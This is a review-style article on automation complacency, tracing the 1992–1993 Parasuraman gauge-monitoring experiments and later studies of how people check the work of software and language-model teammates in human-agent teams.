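# Measuring complacency in teams of people and AI agents by varying the agents' reliability

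## What complacency is and how it was first measured

Automation complacency occurs when a person whose job includes monitoring an automated system checks it less than the job requires, and misses some of its errors or notices them late. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have tried to produce it in the laboratory since the end of the 1980s, at first with tasks taken from the cockpit and the air traffic control room. They decide in advance when an automated system will fail, have a person monitor it, and count the failures the person misses. Experimenters now apply the same method to teams that include AI agents, varying how often an agent fails and recording whether the people on the team stop checking, overlook the failures or do less of the work.

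*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the experiment. A volunteer sits at a computer screen divided into windows. In one window, the volunteer uses a joystick to hold a drifting target in the centre. In another, the volunteer switches pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. A third window shows four gauges with moving pointers. Every so often, one pointer shifts away from the middle of its scale. The software usually detects the shift, lights a red lamp and puts the pointer back. Occasionally it does nothing, so the pointer stays off centre and a green "OK" light stays on. The volunteer then has ten seconds to notice the problem and press a key. The experimenters scripted every failure beforehand, so they could compare the script with the key presses.

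A miss is easy to count but much harder to interpret. The volunteer may have stopped watching the gauges because the software seemed dependable. But the volunteer may also have looked at the gauges without taking in what they showed, been busy with a fuel pump at the time, or sensibly decided that gauges that rarely need intervention deserve only an occasional glance. Every experiment in the field has to address whether a change in behaviour is complacency or one of these other things.

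### Complacency, trust, reliance and automation bias

The term "complacency" came into psychology from aviation safety. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, quotes two early definitions. The 1976 coding manual of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's collection of incident reports, described complacency as self-satisfaction that can lead to lapses of vigilance and rests on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In 1981, Wiener called it "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". Both definitions describe a state of mind, which an investigator cannot observe. Prinzel's main example is the 1987 crash of a Northwest airliner at Detroit. The crew had not used the taxi checklist, which would have shown that the wing flaps and slats were not extended, and the warning system that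 should have alerted them was not working. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to complacent reliance on the automation. This may well be right, but Prinzel is inferring the crew's state of mind from the crash.

Later researchers defined complacency more by what an observer can record. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and used a three-part definition, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) restates. Under this definition, a person is complacent when they are monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than some optimal or normal rate, and performance suffers as a result, typically because the system fails and the person responds late, wrongly or not at all.

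Each part of the definition excludes a case. Someone who was never assigned to watch the system cannot be complacent about it. Someone who checks as often as the situation warrants, but is looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, was unlucky, not complacent. And when someone checks too little but nothing goes wrong, the lapse has had no observable consequence yet. The second part causes the most trouble because it requires a figure for how much checking is enough, and researchers still disagree about how to set one. Without that figure, as Merritt and colleagues point out, the reasoning tends to be circular, because complacency is used to explain the missed failure and the missed failure is the evidence for complacency.

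This definition of complacency does not mention trust, although people often use the two words interchangeably. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot engaged. An attitude leads to an intention, which leads to an action, and circumstances can interfere at each step. An operator may trust an automated controller but have no time to switch it on, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves. Lee and See therefore hold that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, and they warn that a researcher who treats trust as a behaviour will confuse its effects with those of workload or of the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand.

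The gap between attitude and action matters for complacency. Merritt and colleagues note that other work can draw a person's attention away from an automated system even when the person trusts it very little. For example, a nurse with six patients may neglect a monitor despite doubting its reliability. Merritt and colleagues gave 475 online respondents an older complacency scale, made up largely of statements about trust in machines (one item asks whether the respondent feels safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller), and new items about monitoring automation while busy. They then asked how often the respondents would check an automated system in several imagined situations. Only the monitoring items correlated significantly with the answers, with a magnitude of 0.42. This is thin evidence, because both measures are self-reports from a single sitting, and a person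 who says they would check may not do so. The result still fits the view that willingness to trust automation is separate from willingness to monitor it.

Lee and See use the word calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 term for overreliance on automation. Misuse can result in poor monitoring or biased decisions. But calibration does not guarantee good monitoring, because a volunteer might know that the software misses one fault in eight and still not look at the gauges.

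The biased decisions in that definition of misuse fall under automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other information. Suppose the software in the gauge task printed an instruction to shut down pump three, and the volunteer did so without checking the tank. If the instruction was wrong, this is an error of commission, and an experimenter would score it as an incorrect acceptance. Automation bias can also produce errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the aid gave no prompt. These omissions closely resemble the missed gauge, so Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena that both centre on attention. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and neither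 training nor instructions prevent it. Experimenters can distinguish the two by the person's task, using complacency for watching a process that is supposed to run by itself and automation bias for making a choice with a recommendation already in view.

How much a person should check also depends on their role. In a supervisory role, the automated system does the work and the person checks, accepts or overrides it, as a pilot does with an autopilot. In a peer role, the person and the agent both work on the task and neither directs the other. The agent is then an autonomous teammate, which does its share without waiting for a command. For example, a person and a software agent might each search half of a set of satellite images. Checking the agent's half leaves the person less time for their own, and they may never have been told to check it. A supervisor who does not check is neglecting an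 assigned duty, but when the person is a peer, the experimenter has to establish what checking was required before calling them complacent. The founding experiment avoided this problem by giving its volunteers a clearly supervisory role over the gauges.

### The experiment of 1993

Prinzel describes an earlier attempt to produce complacency in the laboratory. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic control task, some of them with an automated aid that advised on possible collisions. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. People reacted slowly to the early failure and faster to the late one, the opposite of what would be expected if they had grown complacent.

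Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh thought that the session had been too short and, more importantly, that the participants had only one task. The reports of complacency from real cockpits came from pilots who were handling several functions at once. The lack of other tasks must be the main explanation, because their own experiment also lasted two hours in total and produced a result within the first session.

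The psychologist Ellen Langer proposed the term premature cognitive commitment for an impression that a person accepts without thought on first meeting something and then reuses, unexamined, whenever they meet it again. Routine, repetition and extremes of workload encourage it. If this also happens with automation, people should stick with their first impression of a system that always performs at the same level, even a mediocre one, but keep checking a system whose performance changes.

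Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this in two experiments. Forty participants completed four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation that ran on a personal computer. They did the tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand, while automation handled the system-monitoring task, which involved watching gauges. The experimenters defined the automation's reliability as the percentage of system malfunctions it detected. According to Prinzel, they randomly assigned participants to automation whose reliability stayed at 87.5 percent, stayed at 56.25 percent, or alternated between the two every ten minutes.

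After about 20 minutes under automation, people whose automation had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation alternated in reliability. The level of reliability seemed to make no difference. Prinzel reports that participants did equally poorly at a constant 87.5 percent and a constant 56.25 percent. Later summaries sometimes blur this point. Merritt and colleagues, for instance, describe complacency in this experiment as greatest when reliability was both high and constant. When people had only the gauges to monitor, without the other two tasks, they detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability no longer affected detection.

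### How the task worked

The 1992 report comes from the same research programme and describes in more detail how the task worked. It has its own sample of 24 adults aged 19 to 43, and its results are separate from those for the 40 participants of 1993.

In that version, the experimenters scheduled 16 malfunctions at unpredictable moments in each ten-minute block, four on each gauge. When the automation caught one, it lit the red lamp and corrected the fault within four seconds, and the participant's response keys did not work until it had finished. When the automation missed one, the fault lasted until the participant pressed the right key or, after ten seconds, the software reset the pointer.

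| Condition | Malfunctions the automation catches per 10-minute block | Failures left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Alternating | 14 and 9 of 16, in turn | 2 and 7, in turn |

Half of the constant group had the high level and half the low, and half of the alternating group started high and half low. Both groups therefore faced an average of four and a half failures per person in each block. This match matters because people detect frequent signals more easily than rare ones, so a simple comparison of good automation with bad could not separate the effect of complacency from the effect of the number of failures.

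The ten-second window determines how the frequency of checking affects the detection rate. Suppose a person glances at the gauges every *T* seconds and always notices a displaced pointer. If *T* is ten or less, the person catches every failure. If *T* is longer, the chance of catching a given failure is 10/*T*, so glancing every 20 seconds catches half of the failures and glancing every 30 seconds catches a third. Real glances are irregular and can miss a displaced pointer, but the example shows a limit of the measure. A person who looks every three seconds and another who looks every nine would both score 100 percent, even though the first checks three times as often.

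The wording of the instructions also matters, because it may well have lowered detection in both groups. During training, the experimenters asked participants to give equal attention to all three tasks. When the experiment itself began, they told participants that the gauges were now automated and that they should concentrate on tracking and fuel. They added that the automation was not completely reliable, and that participants had to supervise it and respond to any malfunction it missed. A conscientious participant could have concluded that the gauges were the lowest priority. The instructions cannot explain why one group did better than the other, since both heard the same words.

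The two groups in the 1992 study did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block, but the alternating group detected significantly more failures in each of the eleven blocks that followed. Its detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low.

The figure of 20 minutes that Parasuraman and colleagues gave in 1993 depends partly on their schedule, so it is not a general estimate of how long complacency takes to develop. The groups received the same treatment for the first ten minutes, because nobody's automation had yet changed reliability level. In each group, half the people had met seven failures and half had met two. The alternating group's experience first differed in the second ten-minute block, so an effect that appears by the 20-minute mark has appeared about as early as this schedule allows. If the experimenters had switched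 levels every five minutes, they might have seen it sooner.

In the 1992 data, both groups detected malfunctions at similar, high rates when they did the gauge task by hand in training. Under automation, the alternating group's detection rate climbed to a high level while the constant group's stayed low. The gap therefore opened at least partly because the alternating group improved, whereas the word complacency suggests that people watch carefully at first and then slacken. The detection scores are consistent both with complacency in the constant group and with the alternating group having learned something from seeing its automation get better and worse.

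For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the automation off to imitate a catastrophic failure, so the person had to handle all 16 malfunctions in each block. The constant group improved but still did not reach the level of the alternating group. This is perhaps the most telling observation in the report, because the constant group's disadvantage persisted even though participants could see that the automation was no longer working. The red lamp never came on and a fault appeared about every 40 seconds on average, so any belief that the software was handling the faults should have disappeared quickly.

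A person's inattention matters most when the automation stops working. If the automation catches a proportion *r* of malfunctions and the person catches a proportion *h* of the rest, together they catch *r* + (1 − *r*)*h*. Suppose, as an invented example, that *h* is 80 percent for a watchful person and 40 percent for an inattentive one. With *r* at 87.5 percent, the totals are 97.5 and 92.5 percent, only 5 points apart. When the automation stops, *r* falls to zero and the totals become 80 and 40 percent. Parasuraman and colleagues found this pattern in 1992, when the combined performance of person and computer was better with alternating automation, particularly after the shutdown. They suggested that the same weakness could limit systems with reliability between 99 and 100 percent, a range their experiment did not test.

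### Could the constant group have been acting sensibly?

One could argue that the constant group divided its attention reasonably and that the experimenters were unfair to call the result complacency. Its members had three tasks and limited attention, had been told that two of the tasks took priority, and lost little by missing a gauge, which reset itself after ten seconds.

The 1992 report contains a fairly good reply. The people with alternating automation caught more failures, and the groups did not differ significantly in tracking or fuel management. The alternating group also took no longer to respond, so they had not traded speed for accuracy. The other group presumably could have done the same. The alternating group's performance is therefore a rough standard for how much checking the situation allowed, although the experimenters did not set it up as one.

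The reply relies on the experimenters' failure to find a difference, but with 24 people they could easily have missed a real drop in performance on the other tasks. The fuel measure was especially noisy. In another study in the same report, which made a different comparison, Parasuraman and colleagues attributed a non-significant result to very high variability between participants on that measure.

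Comparing the two constant reliability levels gives a second argument against the idea that participants allocated their attention sensibly. A glance at the gauges is more likely to catch a failure when the automation misses seven per block than when it misses two, so people who took this into account should have looked more often in the low-reliability condition and caught a larger share. The experimenters found no significant difference between the subgroups, which they called somewhat surprising. It is surprising, because software that misses seven faults out of sixteen is poor, and people who used it for an hour and forty minutes still did badly at catching what it missed. But if the 24 participants split evenly, each subgroup had about six people, and each person's score for a block in the high-reliability condition rested on two events. That is enough data to support the large difference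 between constant and alternating automation, but too little to establish that the level of reliability has no effect. Merritt and colleagues also cite other work in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower.

The experimenters recorded what people caught, how fast they responded and how well they flew, but not where they looked. They therefore observed two of the three parts of the definition directly: participants had the job of supervising the automation, and they missed failures. The experimenters inferred the other part, that participants checked too little, from the missed failures. That inference is reasonable, especially given the comparison between groups, but no reanalysis of the scores could confirm it.

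### Divided attention and expectation

Most later writers have adopted an explanation based on the finding that the effect vanished when the gauges were the only task. People could evidently see the failures and knew how to respond to them. When they also had the tracking and fuel tasks, they had to look away from those tasks to check the gauges. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that operators in this position tend to favour their manual tasks over the automated one. Merritt and colleagues go further and treat this shift of attention towards manual work as the core of complacency. They add that the shift may be rational when the automation is very reliable.

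The 1992 report already contained some of the supporting evidence. In its other study, the experimenters automated one of the three tasks at a time for groups of six people. Tracking improved when software took over the gauges or the fuel, and gauge monitoring improved when software took over the tracking or the fuel. People had moved their freed attention to the tasks they still did by hand, though the benefit shrank with practice. But when the experimenters asked afterwards about small deviations they had planted in the automated task, people reported only half of those in tracking, 40 percent of those on the gauges and a quarter of those in fuel management. They may have noticed some of the others and forgotten them, because the experimenters did not ask after every block, to avoid encouraging people to hunt for deviations.

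Later eye-tracking studies, reviewed by Merritt and colleagues, found that people who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed the automated process. However, where people look does not fully explain why they miss errors. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the comparison with the gauges moved to the centre of the screen. The automation's reliability stayed at 87.5 percent for half of the participants and alternated for the rest. Prinzel reports that people with constant automation still monitored it inefficiently, even though the gauges were no longer at the edge of their vision.

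One result fits this account less well. If the constant group had shifted its attention from the gauges to the manual tasks, it should have done better than the alternating group at tracking or fuel management, but in 1992 it did not. People may already have been tracking as well as they could, or the measures may have been too coarse to show an improvement. Possibly the constant group was not working harder at anything and had just stopped looking at the gauges, even when it had attention to spare. This last explanation is closer to the everyday meaning of complacency than to a theory of competing tasks.

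Divided attention alone also cannot explain why constant automation should be worse than alternating automation. Both groups had the same three tasks and the same average number of failures, but they differed in what they had come to expect. By Langer's account, constant automation let people settle on a view of the software and stop revising it. If the two explanations are combined, people neglect a task only when they have others to do, and their expectations determine which one they neglect.

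A more recent suggestion links the two more closely. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) reports work in which people had a single task, classifying vessels with an automated aid. Its discussion suggests that operators under heavier load might stop tracking the aid's performance and rely on their earlier judgement of it. Busy people would then learn less about the automation, and their outdated opinion would give them less reason to check it. This would explain the slow recovery of the constant group after the shutdown in 1992, but it is a conjecture, since the 2024 study did not vary the number of tasks.

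*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) provides evidence for the role of workload. Its 96 participants, four times the 1992 sample, supervised three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 percent. They were worse at detecting failures when their workload was high. A display's reliability had little effect on detection, and eye tracking showed that participants spread their attention about equally over the three displays. So these participants, too, did not match their checking to the rate of failure, at least when all the displays looked like parts of one system. They failed to detect the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. Every failure in the 1992 gauge task was a miss, accompanied by a green light saying "OK". Detection rates in that task would probably have been higher if the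 automation had raised false alarms instead.

The single-task result has more than one possible explanation. Removing tracking and fuel management ended the competition for attention, but it also reduced the overall workload and made any instruction to concentrate on other tasks pointless, and the comparison cannot separate these changes. A ceiling effect is also possible. A person who only has to watch four gauges may glance at them every two seconds when the automation seems erratic and every six when it seems steady, and still detect every failure within the ten-second window in both cases. Expectation might therefore have influenced how often people checked in the single-task condition without affecting how many failures they missed.

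## Putting people and agents in one team

In the gauge experiments, each volunteer supervised one piece of software, and nobody else depended on how well they did it. In a team experiment, the agent has its own share of a joint task, and the people have to rely on that share. *Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, a review of 101 papers published between 2004 and 2021, defines a human-agent team as one or more people and one or more agents that interact socially, share a goal, depend on each other's work and have distinct roles.

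Depending on a teammate changes what a person has to monitor. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) compares an autopilot with a drone that replaces a military pilot's wingman. The pilot sets the autopilot's heading and altitude and can easily check that it holds them. The drone has to respond to events that nobody specified in advance, and the pilot has to believe it will help. An experimenter therefore has no fixed setting to compare the drone's behaviour with, which makes its failures harder to count. The participant has the same difficulty and may see a failure without recognising it.

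### How the design changes the signs of complacency

How complacency shows up depends on which parts of the task each member can change. A complacent supervisor would approve the agent's work without looking at the evidence, while a complacent peer, such as one of two writers editing the same document, would leave the agent's errors in the text. But someone who never touches the agent's paragraphs may just be respecting a division of labour. If participants can't correct the agent, the experimenter has to give them some way to report errors, because noticing one changes nothing on the screen.

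The experimenter also decides whether one person could finish the task alone. If so, the experimenter can measure each participant's unaided performance and find out whether they leave things to the agent that they would have done better themselves. If the task needs every member, a failure by the agent usually holds up everyone else, so people eventually notice most failures. A complacent person would notice them later, which a count of missed failures would not show.

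When team members can send messages, a person can check on the agent by asking it a question, and the message log records the check without an eye tracker. A fall in the number of questions would indicate complacency only where an unasked question would have exposed an error. Lyons and colleagues note that high-performing human teams also ask fewer questions and still get the information they need, and that people in good teams pass on information before anyone asks for it.

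Adding agents divides the person's attention. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, had 12 students work with either one agent at a time or two at once, and kept the total number of tasks the same. With two agents, the students' average workload rating rose from about 40 to 48. Their ratings of their own situation awareness (what a person knows at a given moment about the state of the task) fell from about 25 to 17. These questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how often the students checked each agent. An overloaded student who checks less may also be using limited attention sensibly rather than being complacent.

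Adding people creates a different problem, because each may assume that someone else is checking. *Human-Agent Team Dynamics* describes an experiment by Gao in which participants either shared responsibility for all the agents or each looked after their own. Participants rated their workload lower when they shared responsibility, but performance did not differ significantly. They may have cooperated efficiently, or each may have left some of the checking to the others. A design with only one person, such as the pursuit game with two autonomous teammates, avoids this ambiguity.

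Whether participants know which teammates are AI agents may affect how often they check their work. Someone who knows a teammate is software may check it less because they believe software is accurate, or more because they distrust it. Someone who thinks the agent is a person may hesitate to question its work for fear of seeming rude. A low rate of checking could therefore come from confidence in the software or from politeness toward a supposed person.

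### An agent that recommends and a person who decides

Teams are simplest to score when the agent only gives advice. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, an operator sends unmanned vehicles to search an area. An assistant program calculates how well each vehicle would do the job from four attributes, such as speed and fuel efficiency, and recommends two options, plan A and plan B. Before deciding, the operator receives up-to-date information that the assistant did not have. This information may be irrelevant, may change a vehicle's score without changing the ranking, or may change the ranking.

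If the new information changes the ranking and the operator still takes the assistant's first choice, the experimenter can record an incorrect acceptance. Convoy-routing experiments work similarly. An agent suggests a route, and a person accepts or rejects it. Every trial has a correct answer and produces one decision, and the experimenter can set how often the advice is wrong.

The score still doesn't show whether the operator ignored the new information or read it and miscalculated. In a second experiment, with 22 students, Xu and colleagues compared a plain display with one that showed more of each agent's reasoning, including the assistant's calculations. Accuracy rose from about 75 to 82 percent with the more detailed display. Some of the errors with the plain display were therefore probably due as much to the screen's design, which made the agent hard to check, as to the students' attitudes.

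This arrangement is barely a team. The assistant never acts on anything, and the operator could in principle do the whole job without it.

### An aircraft crew with an artificial pilot

Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and their colleagues used a task that makes team members depend on each other. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* describes the task, in which a crew of three flies a simulated aircraft by remote control and takes as many photographs of ground targets as it can in a 40-minute mission. The navigator plans the route, the pilot flies the aircraft and the photographer operates the camera. Each trains for one role, and they have to share information about the targets to get a picture.

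*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a project in which a software agent served as the pilot and communicated with two people by text chat. Suppose the agent flies on before the photographer has a usable picture. An attentive crew would notice and send it back. A crew that writes nothing and loses the target may be complacent, or it may have decided that going back would take longer than one picture was worth.

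*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared ten crews whose pilot was the software agent, ten whose pilot was an ordinary participant, and ten whose pilot was an experienced experimenter. The missions included "roadblocks", unexpected events such as an additional target. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* reports that crews with the experimenter as pilot overcame more roadblocks than crews with the agent, which did about as well as crews of three ordinary participants. So the agent looks like a handicap or an adequate substitute, depending on which human pilot it is compared with.

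None of this shows that the people in the agent's crews had stopped monitoring it. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a later review, also reports that crews with an artificial member score lower on a measure of coordinated awareness, and links the lower scores to the agent's own failure to anticipate events and coordinate with the others. The comparison varied who the pilot was, but did not test how people would respond if the same pilot failed more or less often.

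A thesis by Lematta comes closer to that question. Crews with a synthetic pilot faced planned failures over ten missions, some in the automation and some in the pilot's decisions. Lematta counted messages that had new content or passed between a new pair of members, as a sign that a crew was exploring other ways of working. Lematta expected these messages to become rarer over time. High-performing crews varied their messages more. A crew that stops varying its messages may have become complacent, or it may have found a routine that works.

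### A hidden person in place of the agent

In other versions of the aircraft task, a hidden person plays the part of the artificial pilot, a method called Wizard of Oz. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019), crews believed that they were working with an autonomous teammate and rated how much they trusted it. Trust declined over time in low-, medium- and high-performing crews, and was lowest in those that performed worst. However, the low- and medium-performing crews also gave low trust ratings to their human teammates. Poor results may have lowered their opinion of everyone, and the ratings do not show whether anyone checked the pilot less.

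The method is convenient because the experimenter does not have to build an agent that can fly, hold a conversation and fail at set times. Cooke has also argued for it because it lets research on teamwork guide the development of autonomous systems. Without it, researchers could only study agents that engineers have already built.

When a hidden person plays the agent, participants respond both to their belief that the partner is artificial and to that person's abilities. The hidden person can understand a badly worded message that many programs could not. They may wait a few seconds for a slow photographer, and so prevent a failure that the experimenter had not planned to prevent. Over ten missions they will also improve with practice or get tired, so the "agent's" reliability changes unintentionally. If they know what the experiment is meant to show, they may also behave differently from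 one condition to another.

A strict script removes most of these problems. In the search-and-rescue task of *When robots reshape teams*, a navigator, either a human actor or a robot that an experimenter controls, directs two participants to victims. Both navigators give the same information, and only when a participant asks for it in fixed wording. The experimenter selects the robot's lines from a recorded list. However, a partner that speaks only on request is hardly an autonomous teammate.

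Researchers can also keep the partner constant and change only what people believe about it. In *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke told some crews that their pilot was a synthetic agent and others that it was a person in another location. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) describes a comparison of this kind in which the third member was always a person. In preliminary observations, crews tended to ignore the supposed agent and sent it terse messages.

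Believing that a teammate is artificial can also affect performance. In *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, people who thought their teammate was artificial did worse overall, but better on the hardest version of the task. An experimenter who saw only the easier versions might have attributed the poor results to complacency. But complacency would not easily explain the better results on the hardest version, where inattention should presumably have done the most harm.

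### An agent that replaces a player

Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, studied a team with no supervisor. Participants played Dash and Dine, a video game in which characters have one minute to fetch a recipe's ingredients. Four people at one screen made up a "firm" of two pairs. Each player had to coordinate with a partner and avoid colliding with the other pair.

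Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), an interview with Kogut, describes the procedure. Participants played four rounds alone to establish their skill. Then 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds. After the sixth round, the game's built-in computer player replaced one member of some teams. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2019), where economists register experiments in advance, teams would be randomly assigned so that a third got an AI player, a third got a new human player, and the rest stayed unchanged.

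Playing alone, the computer collected 7.5 ingredients per round on average, against 6.4 for people, and only 3 percent of the people beat it. Yet in the first round after the change, teams with a computer player collected 8 percent fewer ingredients than teams that had kept their original members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last round. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* adds that people with an AI player on the team bumped into others more often. The AI player hurt low- and medium-skilled teams most and did not hurt highly skilled teams.

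An earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI* also reports lower trust and less individual effort, which could be signs of complacency, but the results look more like a team that lost a working routine and had to develop a new one. Nobody had asked the players to check the computer, and it was better at the game than nearly all of them. The timing also fits complacency poorly, because people should become more complacent as they get used to a dependable partner, and here the damage was greatest at the start and then faded.

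The teams with a new human player test that explanation, since any change of partner disrupts a routine. Kogut told Harvard Business Review that the AI player's arrival also reduced the performance of the neighbouring all-human pair, whose membership had not changed. Those two people had no AI partner to rely on, so complacency about a partner cannot explain their decline.

### What to compare the team with

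When people who work with an AI agent overlook many of its errors, an experimenter needs to know what the same people would do without the agent before blaming it. One way to estimate this is to have some participants work alone. This solo group is essential for detecting social loafing, which means putting in less effort with others than when alone. A fair solo group is hard to arrange in the aircraft task because three roles have to operate at once, which one person cannot easily manage.

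If people check less carefully with an agent than on their own, the cause could be having a partner of any kind. Researchers can test this with an all-human team, provided the person who replaces the agent does the same job. In Qin (2025), for example, the AI always takes the same role in a three-part control task, so its effect on the other members should be measured against a human in that role, not against the average of all three roles.

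The human partner should also be about as good as the agent. Otherwise the experimenter cannot tell whether people responded to the partner being artificial or to its being better or worse. With the aircraft crews, replacing a novice pilot with an expert changed the conclusion about the agent. The University of Newcastle's *The best team player* (2023) describes a study based on a game like Pong, in which the researchers matched the AI player's skill to that of the human players. Teams of two people still did better than mixed teams, so a difference in skill probably does not explain the result, although equally skilled players may still differ in how well they adjust to a partner.

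In a study of complacency, a human and an artificial partner matched for skill should also be matched for errors, failing equally often, at the same moments and in ways that are equally easy to see. If an agent makes stranger mistakes than a person would, people may catch more of them only because they stand out. *Robots in the moral loop* controlled what the partner contributed by randomly assigning 62 military cadets to a human or a robot adviser for three months, with both advisers giving identical functional support. Adding the same scheduled errors to both advisers' support would turn the design into a test of monitoring.

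### Language-model teammates

Software can now act as the partner without a hidden person operating it. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 2,234 people in the final sample. They randomly assigned participants to work with another person or with an agent that ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Each pair had 40 minutes to write and illustrate advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The software prompted the agent every ten seconds to consider acting. The agent could send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures, but only people could submit an advertisement.

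People with an AI partner submitted 50 percent more advertisements each. Independent raters gave their text higher marks and their images slightly lower ones. When Ju and Aral ran a sample of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

The 50 percent figure is per person. The totals in the paper imply about 5.8 advertisements for each person with an AI partner and 3.8 for each person with a human one. Two people therefore produced about 7.6 between them, more than one person and an agent. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each submission, which may have slowed them down. Ju and Aral describe the AI as a partial substitute for a second person. They had no group of people working alone, so they could not measure how much the agent added.

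People with an AI partner made 73 percent fewer direct edits and sent 56 percent more messages than people in human pairs. Their partner wrote 58 percent of the text, while in human pairs the average share is 50 percent by definition. People may have edited less without being complacent, since a person can read a paragraph carefully and find nothing to change. Those who delegated more to the AI also got better, though less varied, text. After someone praised the AI's work, its share of the writing tended to go up, which suggests that people sensibly gave it more to do when they saw that it was good at the job. To identify complacency, Ju and Aral would have needed to know when the agent made a mistake and whether its partner looked for one.

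Ju and Aral did not tell participants what kind of partner they had until the task was over, but 94.5 percent of those with an AI partner identified it. Only 57.4 percent of those with a human partner answered correctly. Choosing the neutral midpoint of the scale counted as identifying an AI, which somewhat raises the first figure and lowers the second. Participants who recognised the AI sent more messages about the task and fewer social ones. Ju and Aral did not assign recognition at random, so these participants may have differed in other ways from the few who did not recognise it.

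In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, who worked alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Ju and Aral's study had no solo workers. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, according to The Decoder's *AI users can match two-person team performance, study suggests*. However, the participants mostly used the AI as a chatbot, not as an autonomous teammate.

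Both experiments varied whether people had an AI, but not the AI's quality. Ju and Aral's companion experiment, *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), examined how well the personalities of people and their AI partners matched, rather than how often the partner was wrong. Few experiments seem to randomise both the kind of partner and its quality, though the Super Mario experiment was originally going to. In *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"*, Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut (2019) proposed comparing two AI players, one that coordinated well and one that coordinated badly, alongside the new human players. By October 2019 they had dropped the weaker AI from the registered design and cut the planned sample from 320 people to 240.

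ZME Science's *Dumb AI still pretty good* describes an earlier experiment by Shirado that came close to this. It used 230 networks of 20 players in a game about coordinating colours. Some networks included three bots that made deliberate mistakes at different rates. The players could not tell the bots from people. But Shirado was testing whether simple bots could help the group, and nobody had the job of catching their mistakes.

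A full design would have four groups, whose partners would be a reliable human, an unreliable human, a reliable AI or an unreliable AI. Suppose, for example, that people check 60 percent of an unreliable partner's work, whether it is a human or an AI. With a reliable partner, they check 50 percent if it is human and 20 percent if it is an AI. Higher reliability then reduces checking by 10 percentage points for the human and 40 for the AI, and the 30-point difference is the effect of having an AI partner. If both partners make the same errors with the same consequences, the best rate of checking is the same for both, so the failure rates alone could not justify the difference. Participants might still have good reasons to expect fewer problems from one partner at first, but those reasons should carry less weight as they see more of its work.

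## Setting and checking an agent's reliability

An experimenter who compares a reliable AI partner with an unreliable one has to decide how the unreliable one will fail. Most papers summarize that decision as a percentage, but two agents that are both "80 percent reliable" can behave so differently that a sensible person would check one constantly and the other hardly at all.

### What a percentage leaves out

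An agent's reliability percentage depends on what the experimenter counts. In the gauge task, Parasuraman and colleagues counted malfunctions. Their 87.5 percent reliable automation missed two ten-second malfunctions in each ten-minute block, so the gauges showed a missed malfunction for at most 20 of the 600 seconds. Measured by seconds, the same automation would be almost 97 percent reliable, and the worse automation, which caught only 56.25 percent of malfunctions, would be more than 88 percent reliable.

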